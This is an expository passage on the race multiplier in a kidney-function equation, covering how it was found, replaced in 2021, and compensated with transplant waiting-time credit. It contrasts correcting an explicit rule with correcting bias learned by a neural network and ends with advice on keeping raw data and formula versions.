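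The kidney formula is a hard test for one defense of encoded knowledge, that people can find and change a bad written rule, while the same prejudice in a network is hidden among thousands of weights. The rule was easy to find. Its developers had published the multiplier, and before 2021 laboratory reports typically printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, according to HCPLive. Even so, the 1999 equation was not replaced until 2021, and patients got no waiting time back until 2023.

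Doctors could see the equation in print, but that did not mean they thought about it. Black Enterprise (2026) reports that such equations are so deeply embedded in medical software that many doctors may not realise how often they affect decisions. Doctors who did see the two results had little reason to object to a number backed by a published equation. Forsythe described this danger, in which a contestable opinion starts to look like a fact. People can also find a fault without a readable rule, as Obermeyer and colleagues did in the health-cost algorithm.

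The reply is much more convincing about what happened after people decided to act. The task force needed ten months, and the repair itself only required replacing one equation. Because everyone knew exactly what the multiplier did, hospitals could also work out who had lost time and how much. The American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants* describes Craig Merritt, who received a kidney in 2023, a few days after learning that he would get credit for four years. With a neural network, a hospital could retrain without the faulty data and compare the results, but it could not correct a patient's old score by dividing it by 1.159.

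Even this correction depended on old laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients who were eligible for credit at one transplant centre. Of these, 109 received it, 104 lacked the records that the policy required, and nine had died.

A hospital that builds such knowledge into a network can prepare for the same problem by keeping the raw measurements as well as the calculated estimates, and by recording which version of each formula and rule went into the training data. It can then recalculate the estimates and retrain the network when a formula or rule turns out to be wrong. If it keeps only the estimates, it may not be able to tell which patients the old rule affected.
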